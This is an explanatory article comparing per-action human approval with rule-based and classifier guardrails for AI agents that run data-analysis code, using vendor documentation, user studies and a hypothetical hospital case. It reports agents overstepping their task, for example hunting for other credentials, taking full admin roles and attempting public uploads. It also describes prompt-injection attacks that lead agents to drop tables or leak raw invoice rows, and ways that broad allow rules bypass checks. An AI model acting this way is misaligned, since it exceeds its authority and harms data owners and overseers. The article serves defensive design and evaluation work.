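# Human approval and selective guardrails for AI-written code in data analysis

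## AI-written code in data analysis and where it can be checked

An AI agent for data analysis is a large language model (a program trained to generate text, including computer code) that can run the code it writes. A chatbot can suggest a few lines of Python for an analyst to copy, read and run, whereas an agent runs the code itself, reads the output and decides what to do next. Agents now exist for most kinds of data work. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, maps forty-five of them to six stages of a project, from acquiring the data to monitoring a finished model.

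AI-written code runs on real datasets, so someone has to decide what to check and when. One design, universal approval, requires a person to approve every action that runs code or changes something. An action is one thing the agent asks to do, such as running a script, a database query or a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). The other design, a selective guardrail, checks actions automatically, lets routine ones run, and blocks risky ones or refers them to a person.

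Human approval or selective guardrails are needed because running code permits so much. Couch and Altman (2025), in *Privacy and AI Assistants*, write that a model able to run Python and R can do essentially anything on the user's computer. They work for Posit, a maker of data-analysis software, and still defend letting the model run code. They argue that a read-only assistant would be far less useful, that current models tend not to run anything too risky, and that the user can review code before it runs. Their defence depends partly on the user actually reading that code, which is also the assumption behind universal approval.

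### From request to answer

*DSGym* (2026), a framework for testing and training data-science agents, uses a simple version of the agent's cycle. The model receives the request and writes a short plan, then a block of Python. The surrounding software runs the Python and returns the output to the model as text. The model reads the whole history, including its own code and every output, and writes the next plan and block of code. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer instead of more code.

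Real systems add steps around this core. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) describes Talk2Data, a system that answers spoken and typed questions about a table. Talk2Data first gives the model the table's column names and types, a few sample rows, and the range of each numeric column. The model then decides whether the question needs code. For example, it needs code to show a distribution but not to list the columns. If the code fails, the software catches the error and turns it into an explanation for the user.

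Genie Code, the agent of the data-platform company Databricks, plans, runs code, uses the outputs to improve its results and fixes errors automatically, according to Databricks' *Genie Code*. It works mostly in notebooks, which are documents made of code cells with each cell's output underneath. Because the agent responds to an error by trying something else, one request can lead to a long series of actions that the user never described.

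The model can change data only through code that other software runs, so a check can intercept that code before it runs. The model's information about the data also comes only from what the software sends it, which may include individual records.

### Four places for a check

A proposed action can be checked before the code runs. In Genie Code, the user may see the code with Allow and Skip buttons, according to Databricks' *Use Genie Code for data science*. Written rules can also decide without a person. An allow rule lets actions that match a pattern run without asking, and a deny rule forbids them. Another option is a classifier, a model that reads a proposed action and decides whether it may run. All of these checks rely on the text of the action, which does not always show what the action will do. For example, a database can hold stored procedures, small programs that a user runs by name.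 According to *Permission modes*, the documentation for an agent from the cloud database company Snowflake, the agent cannot always determine what a procedure will do, so the software may ask again about a call that the user has already chosen to "always allow".

Limits applied while the code runs can make some harms impossible, whatever the code contains. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code can reach. In Talk2Data's sandbox, code can use only a fixed list of libraries and cannot access the file system, the operating system or the network. The sandbox also stops computations that run too long. Al Awad and colleagues accept that some legitimate requests fail as a result. Database permissions are a looser limit of the same type. Genie Code, for example, can read only the tables that its user can read.

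After the code has run, a person or a program can inspect what it changed and undo the changes if necessary. Genie Code sometimes stops at this point and asks the user to choose Continue or Reject. The AI company Anthropic relies on this kind of inspection in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier, partly because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier states of the files. Inspection afterwards is of little help when the effect cannot be reversed, for example when the code has sent data to an outside server.

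The last place to check is the result, which is the number, table or chart that the agent produces. The reviewer has to ask whether it is correct and whether it is safe to release. Disclosure control means checking results so that nobody can identify a person from them. Neither question concerns what the code did to the computer, and code that passed every earlier check can still produce a result that is both wrong and unsafe to release.

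### The two designs in current software

Several products for data analysis offer both human approval and selective guardrails, and let the user switch between them. Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code* describes two modes. In "Ask first", the user approves each tool as it runs. In "Auto-approve", a classifier compares each action with the user's request. Auto-approve is the default for new users, but Databricks calls it "a productivity feature, not a security boundary" and advises customers to keep it off when they work with production data or in sensitive workspaces.

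Posit's assistant has a similar range of approval modes. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* described two of them in June 2026: a Restricted mode that asks the user to confirm everything, and a default mode that runs safe operations and asks only about risky ones. A newer edition also describes an "auto" mode, which is looser than the default, and says administrators can set the loosest mode that users may choose.

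In practice, the designs overlap more than the names of the modes suggest. A user who answers an approval request with "always allow" creates an allow rule, and the tool no longer needs approval. In Snowflake's Default Approvals mode, approving a tool once typically covers it for the rest of the chat, so the mode is closer to a selective guardrail that the user creates through approvals than to universal approval.

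Universal approval also needs a person at the screen. Agents in Databricks' scheduled jobs always run with auto-approve. This keeps the jobs moving, but according to Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs*, customers can't turn it off or review actions before they run. Snowflake recommends Default Approvals for overnight work, even though the agent will stall at the first request that nobody answers.

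### Speed, control and coverage

Speed is how long a task takes, including time spent waiting for a check. Control is how reliably a check stops an unwanted action before it takes effect, and who decides. Coverage is which actions and which kinds of harm the check examines.

Two error rates put a number on the reliability part of control. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose that a check examines 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. (These counts are invented, and an action that the check refers to a person counts as blocked.)

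| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All actions | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

- False-negative rate = harmful actions let through ÷ all harmful actions = 5 ÷ 50 = 10%
- False-positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions = 19 ÷ 950 = 2%

The rates can mislead because each has its own denominator. Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, 19 of the 64 blocks in the table, about 30%, are false alarms, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones.

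The rates apply to human approvers as well as to software. Approving many requests in a row can wear down a person's attention, an effect known as approval fatigue. In one experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Both rates describe only the actions that the check examined. Suppose the same agent took 5,000 actions in all, and allow rules let 4,000 of them run without being checked. If 50 of those 4,000 were harmful, there were 100 harmful actions in total, and 55 of them ran, including 5 that the check missed and 50 that bypassed it. The system as a whole therefore let through 55% of harmful actions, even though the check's false-negative rate was still 10%.

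These gaps are deliberate. Claude Code's auto mode runs file reads, searches and in-project edits without a classifier check. Snowflake's Auto mode likewise approves file reads, edits in the user's workspace and read-only database queries. This is a sensible way to save programmers time, since reading a source file rarely does harm. But the exempt actions make up much of an analyst's job, and a read-only query can return patients' names as easily as a count.

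Anthropic closed one such gap by having auto mode set aside allow rules that let any Python script run. Many users had written these rules, which would otherwise keep the commands most capable of causing damage from reaching the classifier.

The rates also depend on what the evaluator counts as harmful. Genie Code's classifier permits deleting a table if the user named it and asked for its deletion, but is designed to block the same command if the user never mentioned the table. To count a command as harmful or harmless, the evaluator therefore also needs the user's request and has to judge what it authorised.

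The false-negative rates also don't reflect severity, because they count every miss equally. When Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it graded harm separately on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A check that misses only overwritten scratch files is better than one that misses only deletions from production databases, even if their false-negative rates are the same.

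### Kinds of harm

*Destroyed or altered data* is the most familiar kind. In one incident logged by Anthropic, an agent attempted migrations (changes to how a database stores its contents) on a production database. In analysis, the alteration can be much less dramatic, such as a script saving its cleaned data over the original file.

*Disclosure* means that information reaches someone who should not have it. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. Less obviously, data can also leave through the agent's normal operation. Couch and Altman describe an analyst who asks an assistant about a clinical trial. The assistant runs R code on the patients' data, and the output, which contains confidential health information, goes to the model. Whether that amounts to a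 disclosure depends largely on who operates the model and on what terms. Databricks states that its outside model providers do not store the prompts and responses they process. A published table can also reveal something about a person if it counts very few people.

*Access beyond the task* occurs when an agent obtains or uses permissions that the work does not require. An agent at Anthropic, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full administrative control. An agent can also start with more permissions than it needs. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope*, the company's agent has every permission of the user's active role by default, though the user can narrow a session's permissions before work begins. By default, an analyst whose active role can delete tables passes that permission to an agent that only needs to count rows.

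Code can produce a wrong result without doing anything a security check would flag. A silent error is a mistake in an analysis that raises no error message and yields a plausible result. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably models analyse tables, includes a test for one kind of silent error. The test adds a few rows that are not observations, such as summary or sample rows, and labels them as such within the table. A model that uses the labels to exclude these rows gets the original answer. If it treats them as data, it gets a different answer, but the code still runs without an error.

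### What causes the harm

The same harmful action can have different causes. Anthropic attributes much of the harmful behavior it has seen to overeager agents, which understand the user's goal but take more initiative than the user would approve. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Such actions are hard to spot because each looks like reasonable problem-solving.

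An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, without any such overreach. For example, it might mistake a shared database for a test copy. Honest mistakes also include errors of analysis, such as counting a summary row as an observation.

Prompt injection is text in a file, table or web page that an agent mistakes for instructions. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows through agents, gives an example with a shop's database. A hostile merchant writes a product description for matcha tea that includes instructions to ignore earlier prompts and drop the users table. An agent asked to summarise the products reads the description and deletes the table. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them. Agents for data analysis are especially exposed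 because users often want them to read text that other people wrote.

An injected instruction can look harmless. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a program that steals the user's data. This would look like ordinary preparation to a classifier that compares actions with the user's request.

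Anthropic lists another possible cause, a model pursuing its own goal, but reported in its account of auto mode that the company was not seeing this in practice at the time.

### A hospital example

A hypothetical case can show how these harms arise in a single analysis. A hospital analyst asks an agent for the in-hospital death rate by ward. The source table holds 48,000 admissions, 2,400 of which ended in death. The blood-pressure reading is missing for 6,000 admissions, 900 of which ended in death. The request does not mention blood pressure.

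The agent takes five steps:

1. It reads the table.
2. It drops the 6,000 rows that lack a blood-pressure reading. This leaves 42,000 admissions and 1,500 deaths, which lowers the overall death rate.
3. It overwrites the source table with the reduced one, so that the hospital's own table now holds 42,000 admissions.
4. It sends patient postcodes to an outside web service.
5. It prints a table of results in which one cell counts only two patients.

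## Asking a person to approve every action

Requiring approval for every action works only as well as the person judges the requests. That judgment depends on what each request shows and how closely the person is still reading after dozens of them.

### A request and its four answers

Suppose the hospital analyst is using Snowflake's agent in Default Approvals mode and asks for the death rate by ward. The agent writes a database query and passes it to a tool, a function that lets it query a database, run a terminal command or fetch a web page. Because the call could have side effects, the software pauses, shows the analyst the query and offers four answers.

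| Answer | This action | Later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Runs | The software asks again |
| Allow for session | Runs | The tool runs without asking for the rest of the chat |
| Always allow | Runs | The tool runs without asking on this machine, in later chats too |
| Reject | Does not run, and the agent tries something else | The software asks again |

After "allow once" or "reject", every later action still needs the user's approval. The other two answers create allow rules, one for the current chat and one that lasts until the user resets it. The lasting rule can easily stay in force after the reason for it is gone. An analyst might choose "always allow" for terminal commands while exploring a public dataset, and the rule would still apply when they opened patient records on the same machine a month later.

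Snowflake makes approvals narrower for database statements. Each approval covers only the statement the user saw, so a query with a different target or arguments triggers a new request. This gives analysts more control, but an ordinary analysis can involve dozens of slightly different queries, and each one interrupts their work. Snowflake advises people who repeatedly run the same stored procedure to choose "allow for session" or to bypass approvals in a trusted context.

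Default Approvals also lets the agent edit most files without asking, even before the user has clicked anything. The exceptions Snowflake names are settings and project files, not data files, so an analyst who wants to approve every change to a folder of CSV files has to add a pattern for that folder. Web addresses have their own rules, which can treat a request to a site and the site's response separately. This is useful because a request can leak patients' postcodes and a response can contain a prompt injection.

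For scheduled work, Snowflake suggests running a new automation once by hand and approving the tools it needs. Later runs proceed without approval requests, on data that nobody had seen when the user approved the tools.

### What the request leaves out

When a command runs a script, the user can't tell from the command alone what the script will do. The paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

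In the hospital example, the agent could put all five steps into one script. Snowflake's default settings would normally let it write the script without asking, and the analyst would then get a single request to run a file with a name like "ward_mortality.py". By accepting that request, the analyst would approve the dropped rows, the overwritten table and the transfer of postcodes.

Even an approval request that shows the whole action can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name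 is unremarkable. The user would have to know how the agent built the file to see the problem.

This matters a great deal in data analysis, where most tables are derived from other tables. A file called "summary.csv" may contain counts by ward or one row per patient.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In its documentation, Snowflake assumes that a user who sees a command caused by a prompt injection will reject it. Anthropic tested a similar assumption in an experiment published in August 2026, as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

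Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

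The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
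| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' false-negative rate was about 86%, and the classifier's was 11%. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring every command to pass both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

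The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the result, since testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even near the start.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison between early and late commands is between different testers, not the same people before and after they grew tired. Anthropic does not explain how the experimenters chose when to make the replacement. If the choice was not random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the beginning.

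The experiment as a whole has other limits. Anthropic makes the classifier and was arguing for its wider use. The testers had no data of their own at stake, and a hospital analyst who could lose years of admissions records might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A script that drops incomplete rows would be much harder to spot. A check that blocked everything would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either arm.

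Willison accepts the main conclusion, that constant approval requests will not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity (7 on Anthropic's 10-point scale) that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, 2.4% did. These users had something at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. However, a model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an average session.

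### How people use approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. This rate doesn't show by itself whether they are paying attention, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will also approve 97% of them. The experiment is more informative because it shows how people respond to harmful requests.

Users' efforts to avoid approval requests are better evidence that the requests are a burden. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that allow any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every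 five weeks.

A rule that allows all Python is especially tempting for data analysts, because almost everything they ask for runs as Python. The rule removes approval requests for harmless plots, but also for scripts that overwrite the source table.

Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report similar figures from one week of interactive command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for approval before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests, so they refused about five of every 1,000 tool calls. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions started in a mode that runs all tools without asking. The figures therefore describe a design that already let most actions run without approval. Like Anthropic, Amazon published its figures to introduce an automatic reviewer, so both companies had a reason to stress how tiresome approvals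 are.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough to make an informed choice.

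For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

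About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 98.1% were more willing to approve read-only access than other kinds. Most (61.7%) also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Favoring read-only requests is reasonable for programmers, but in data analysis it conflicts with protecting sensitive data, because a query that selects every patient's diagnosis is also read-only.

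### Careful code review and careless approval

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found little sign that those who review code most carefully are also the most careful approvers. Respondents reported how often they approved seven types of action, such as reading secrets, accessing personal or regulated data and running destructive commands, without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type.

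The figure was 61% among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 67% among the others. This difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42).

Skill at code review may not carry over to approving actions, because a reviewer reads finished code and can return to it, while a person approving an action has to predict its effects in the middle of a task. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed in a file) were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including access to personal data and changes to production databases.

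Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that respondents granted in 11 development activities with their approval habits for the seven types of action. They found this pattern in 48 of the 77 combinations, with weak to moderate correlations of 0.16 to 0.43. Autonomy in documentation and research work had no significant link to approval habits.

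Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests, but the link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Training analysts by telling them about past accidents may therefore do little to improve their approvals.

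The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. This is some evidence that higher stakes do not restore attention.

All of these answers are self-reports, and the survey cannot show what caused what. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues discarded most of their 583 submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise unusable, so the sample also calls for some caution.

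### The case for asking a person

The best argument for universal approval is that the data's owner knows things that are unavailable to any automatic check. A hospital analyst may know that blood pressure is often missing for patients who arrived close to death, so dropping those rows would distort the death rate. They may also know that a table labelled "copy" is the only one left, or that the ethics approval forbids sending postcodes to anyone outside the hospital. This information may not appear in the code or the user's request, and a classifier given only those two inputs cannot use it.

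Universal approval also makes responsibility clear. If something goes wrong, the hospital knows who approved the action and had the authority to refuse it, whereas a classifier's mistake leaves the hospital, the vendor and the user to argue over who is responsible. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Human supervision can work in favourable conditions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied interfaces designed to manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But several participants became so focused on the agent that they noticed less of everything else.

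Data owners do have knowledge that can help them judge an action, but only if the approval request brings it to mind. A request that shows only "python3 ward_mortality.py" gives an analyst no reason to think about missing blood-pressure readings, while one that says "this script removes 6,000 of 48,000 admissions" probably does. No experiment described here tested data owners on their own data, so they could do much better than paid testers. The survey of safety-critical developers gives some reason to doubt that, but it isn't decisive.

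The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, because a record that someone clicked "allow" shows who is accountable but not whether they evaluated anything. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some kept prompting and approving, and cared only whether the final result worked. In a follow-up experiment, 36 programmers often missed defects that caused no visible failure, and were highly confident when they did. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers worried about having to answer for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. An organisation that relies on approvals for accountability may blame people who had no realistic chance of preventing the harm.

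### Fewer requests

If fatigue is the problem, asking for approval less often should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. It treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, so referring too many actions to a person can make the system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

There is less experimental support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or deleting an old timesheet. One group decided whether to approve each action and blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. For another group, a model let eight harmless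 actions run and left the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones, for the person to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the unnecessary actions.

The second group had just over half as many requests, and a much larger share of them should have been refused, yet its members were no better at refusing. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, so a shorter queue may have had no fatigue to reduce. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a shorter queue makes people more sceptical.

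A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved everything one at a time. Yan cannot explain the difference, and the comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which requests people saw. The group that wrote rules felt no less in control than the others.

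These refusal rates are much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The table also includes the result for an ordinary approval request in an experiment that Hossain and colleagues ran with 80 volunteers.

| Experiment | Harmful or unnecessary requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action approved individually | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

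The experiments differ in many ways, including the tasks, the wording of requests and the length of the sessions, but the frequency of bad requests probably matters a lot. People who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to stay suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one among many routine requests. Real data analysis is closer to Anthropic's case, so the two higher figures are likely to overstate how well human approvers perform in practice.

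### Fuller requests

The content of approval requests seems to matter more than their number. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious actions, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the request. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the malicious actions. Adding the exact details of the tool call reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth version contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. People who saw this version approved 24.2% of the malicious actions.

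Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. The fuller requests also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate actions, with the false-positive rate rising from 8.3% for the short description to 14.2% for the consequence statement. The typical decision also took about twice as long.

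The consequence statement gave no benefit over the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 in both versions. That is a serious gap for data analysis, where a published table may be six transformations away from the patient records. Also, if the software traces a file's origins wrongly when it produces the statement, the approver gets a confidently worded but misleading request.

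For the hospital analyst, a useful request would show how many rows a script removes, which tables it overwrites and any outside address that receives data. Software has to analyse the action before the person sees it to provide these details, so a system that asks a person to approve every action already relies on an automatic check.

### Approving the plan

Another option is to ask the user to approve the whole plan once, before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. A plan is also easier to judge because it describes an approach in ordinary language when the user is already thinking about the task, whereas a command interrupts them later.

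However, a user may reject a safe action simply because they wanted something else. Wu and colleagues found that developers step in mostly when an agent has misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Plan approval works well for the first two problems, which are more common.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a system that offered both kinds of approval. Twelve employees of a large technology company could edit the agent's plan, watch it work, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. They still missed small errors with large effects. One task, a simple analysis with a definite answer, was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong.

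The same researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a later study, also with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who were wrong often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a sensible-looking plan may reassure people about a result they ought to check. The studies are small, but they tested plan approval and action approval together, on tasks much like an analyst's.

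In the hospital example, a plan might read "calculate deaths by ward, excluding incomplete records". An analyst who knows why the blood-pressure readings are missing could object to the exclusion before any code exists, which is an advantage over being asked to approve a script. The plan would probably not mention overwriting the source table or sending postcodes to an outside service. The agent may not choose those steps until it starts work, and a prompt injection can add new ones after the analyst approves the plan.

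## Fixed rules that flag risky operations

With a rule-based guardrail, someone decides before the agent starts work which actions may run, which may not, and which need a person's approval. Software then applies those rules to every action the agent proposes. Because software doesn't get tired, it checks the fiftieth action the same way as the first. But it can act only on what the rules describe, and in data analysis the rules usually describe code.

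### How a rule decides

A rule pairs a pattern with an effect. Besides allow and deny rules, many products have ask rules, which hold a matching action until a person answers. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists all three for Copilot, its coding assistant.

Posit Assistant, Posit's agent for R and Python, keeps its rules in a settings file. These lines follow an example in Posit's *Configuration File*:

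```json
"bash": { "git *": "allow", "rm *": "deny" },
"edit": "ask"
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, and an asterisk stands for any text. Under these rules, the assistant can run `git status` without asking. It can't run `rm old_results.csv`, which would delete a file, and it has to ask before editing any file.

The software first breaks the action into parts that the rules can match. One line of shell text can join several commands, so Posit Assistant splits the line and checks each command. Some shell syntax makes this impossible. If an administrator's deny or ask rule could match a part the software couldn't check, Posit requires a person to answer before the command runs.

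Several rules can match the same action, so their order matters. Posit Assistant gives them this priority, from highest to lowest:

1. The administrator's deny rules
2. Approvals that the user has given for the conversation or project
3. The administrator's ask and allow rules
4. The project's settings, then the user's settings for all projects
5. The administrator's default rules
6. Built-in protections, then each tool's default

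If none of these settles the matter, the assistant asks the user. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings*, its policy also checks deny patterns first, and an administrator can add an allowlist that blocks everything not on it. Without an allowlist, the policy permits any action that no pattern mentions, unless the administrator changes the default. A gap in the rules is therefore more likely to let an action through under Snowflake's policy, whereas a Posit user is more likely to get an extra question.

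### Posit Assistant's modes

The approval mode determines what happens to actions that no rule has explicitly allowed or denied.

| Mode | Runs without a question | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Only what a setting explicitly allows | The user decides |
| Normal | Also operations that Posit treats as safe | The user decides |
| Auto | Safe operations, as in Normal | A classifier decides on most |
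| YOLO | Nearly everything | Deny rules and required confirmations still apply |

Normal was the default in June 2026, but Posit has since changed the default to Auto. In the essay *Help! My coding agent can run code*, one of the assistant's developers warns that asking for approval each time quickly becomes "security theatre".

In Normal mode, safe operations include reading files and running simple commands such as `ls`, which lists a folder's contents. Posit gives editing files and running shell commands as examples of risky actions. In describing the modes, Posit doesn't specify whether running R or Python code counts as risky, although that is most of what an analyst asks for. Posit warned beta testers that the assistant could run arbitrary R code automatically.

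Restricted mode requires the user's approval even to read a file. It applies automatically to any project folder the user has not marked as trusted, because a folder can contain its own settings file, and a project downloaded from a stranger could include rules that approve dangerous commands. Once the user trusts a folder, it stays trusted across sessions, so the user may never notice if a colleague later adds a permissive rule.

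Some protections apply in every mode. The assistant's file-reading tool cannot open `.env` and `.Renviron` files, which often contain passwords. Posit warns, however, that a shell command with access to such files can still read the secrets in them. Similarly, a rule that blocks the editing tool from changing a folder of raw data would not stop a Python script from writing to that folder.

If a hospital caps the mode at Normal, its analysts can't choose Auto or YOLO. Where YOLO is available, an administrator's ask rule still requires a person's answer. If the assistant is running unattended, it declines the action because nobody can answer. This can leave an overnight job unfinished, but it is a better default for patient records than approving everything.

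An administrator's allow rule can override a user's deny rule. By contrast, administrators of Amazon's Kiro can only tighten the rules. Kiro's approach suits sensitive data better, because an analyst who has forbidden a tool in one project may know something about the data that the administrator doesn't.

### Reading the command's name

The simplest rules look at the start of a command. Both of these commands delete the same file:

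```bash
rm old_results.csv
find . -name "old_results.csv" -delete
```

A rule against `rm *` matches only the `rm` command. *Help! My coding agent can run code* argues that such prefix rules fail because the designers of command-line tools never grouped safe and dangerous operations by prefix. For example, `gh issue list` displays a project's open issues and `gh issue delete` removes one, so a rule that allows everything starting with `gh issue` permits both.

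A script's name gives little indication of what the script does, whether a human or a rule is checking it. Many Claude Code users have written rules that allow `python3 *`, so these rules permit almost anything that the user's account can do. A script can overwrite files, send data to a website, or run the same `rm` command that another rule forbids.

The essay argues that a tool that runs any R code is exactly as dangerous as one that runs any shell command, because R code can start a shell command and a shell command can start R. By this reasoning, an organisation that writes careful rules for the shell but lets R run freely has gained little.

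Despite its name, Posit's sandbox mode for Windows works by matching commands. It runs a shell command only if every part is on a built-in list of safe, read-only commands. Its weakness is that the list applies only to the shell, so the assistant's R and Python tools work as normal.

### Reading the syntax tree

A check can look inside the code by building its syntax tree, a structured outline of the program that Python and R both create before running anything. Consider three lines of Python:

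```python
# do not use to_csv on the source file
print("to_csv")
admissions.to_csv("admissions.csv")
```

A search for the text "to_csv" finds all three lines, although only the last one writes a file. In the syntax tree, the comment is gone and the printed text appears as a string. The last line appears as a function call:

```text
Call
  function: to_csv, belonging to admissions
  argument: "admissions.csv"
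```

A rule that checks parsed code can flag calls to `to_csv` without flagging comments that mention it. It can also compare the file name with a list of protected files. The same check works for R code, for example on calls to `write.csv`. The simple R tool in the essay parses the code in one line and runs it in the next, so the check could go between those lines.

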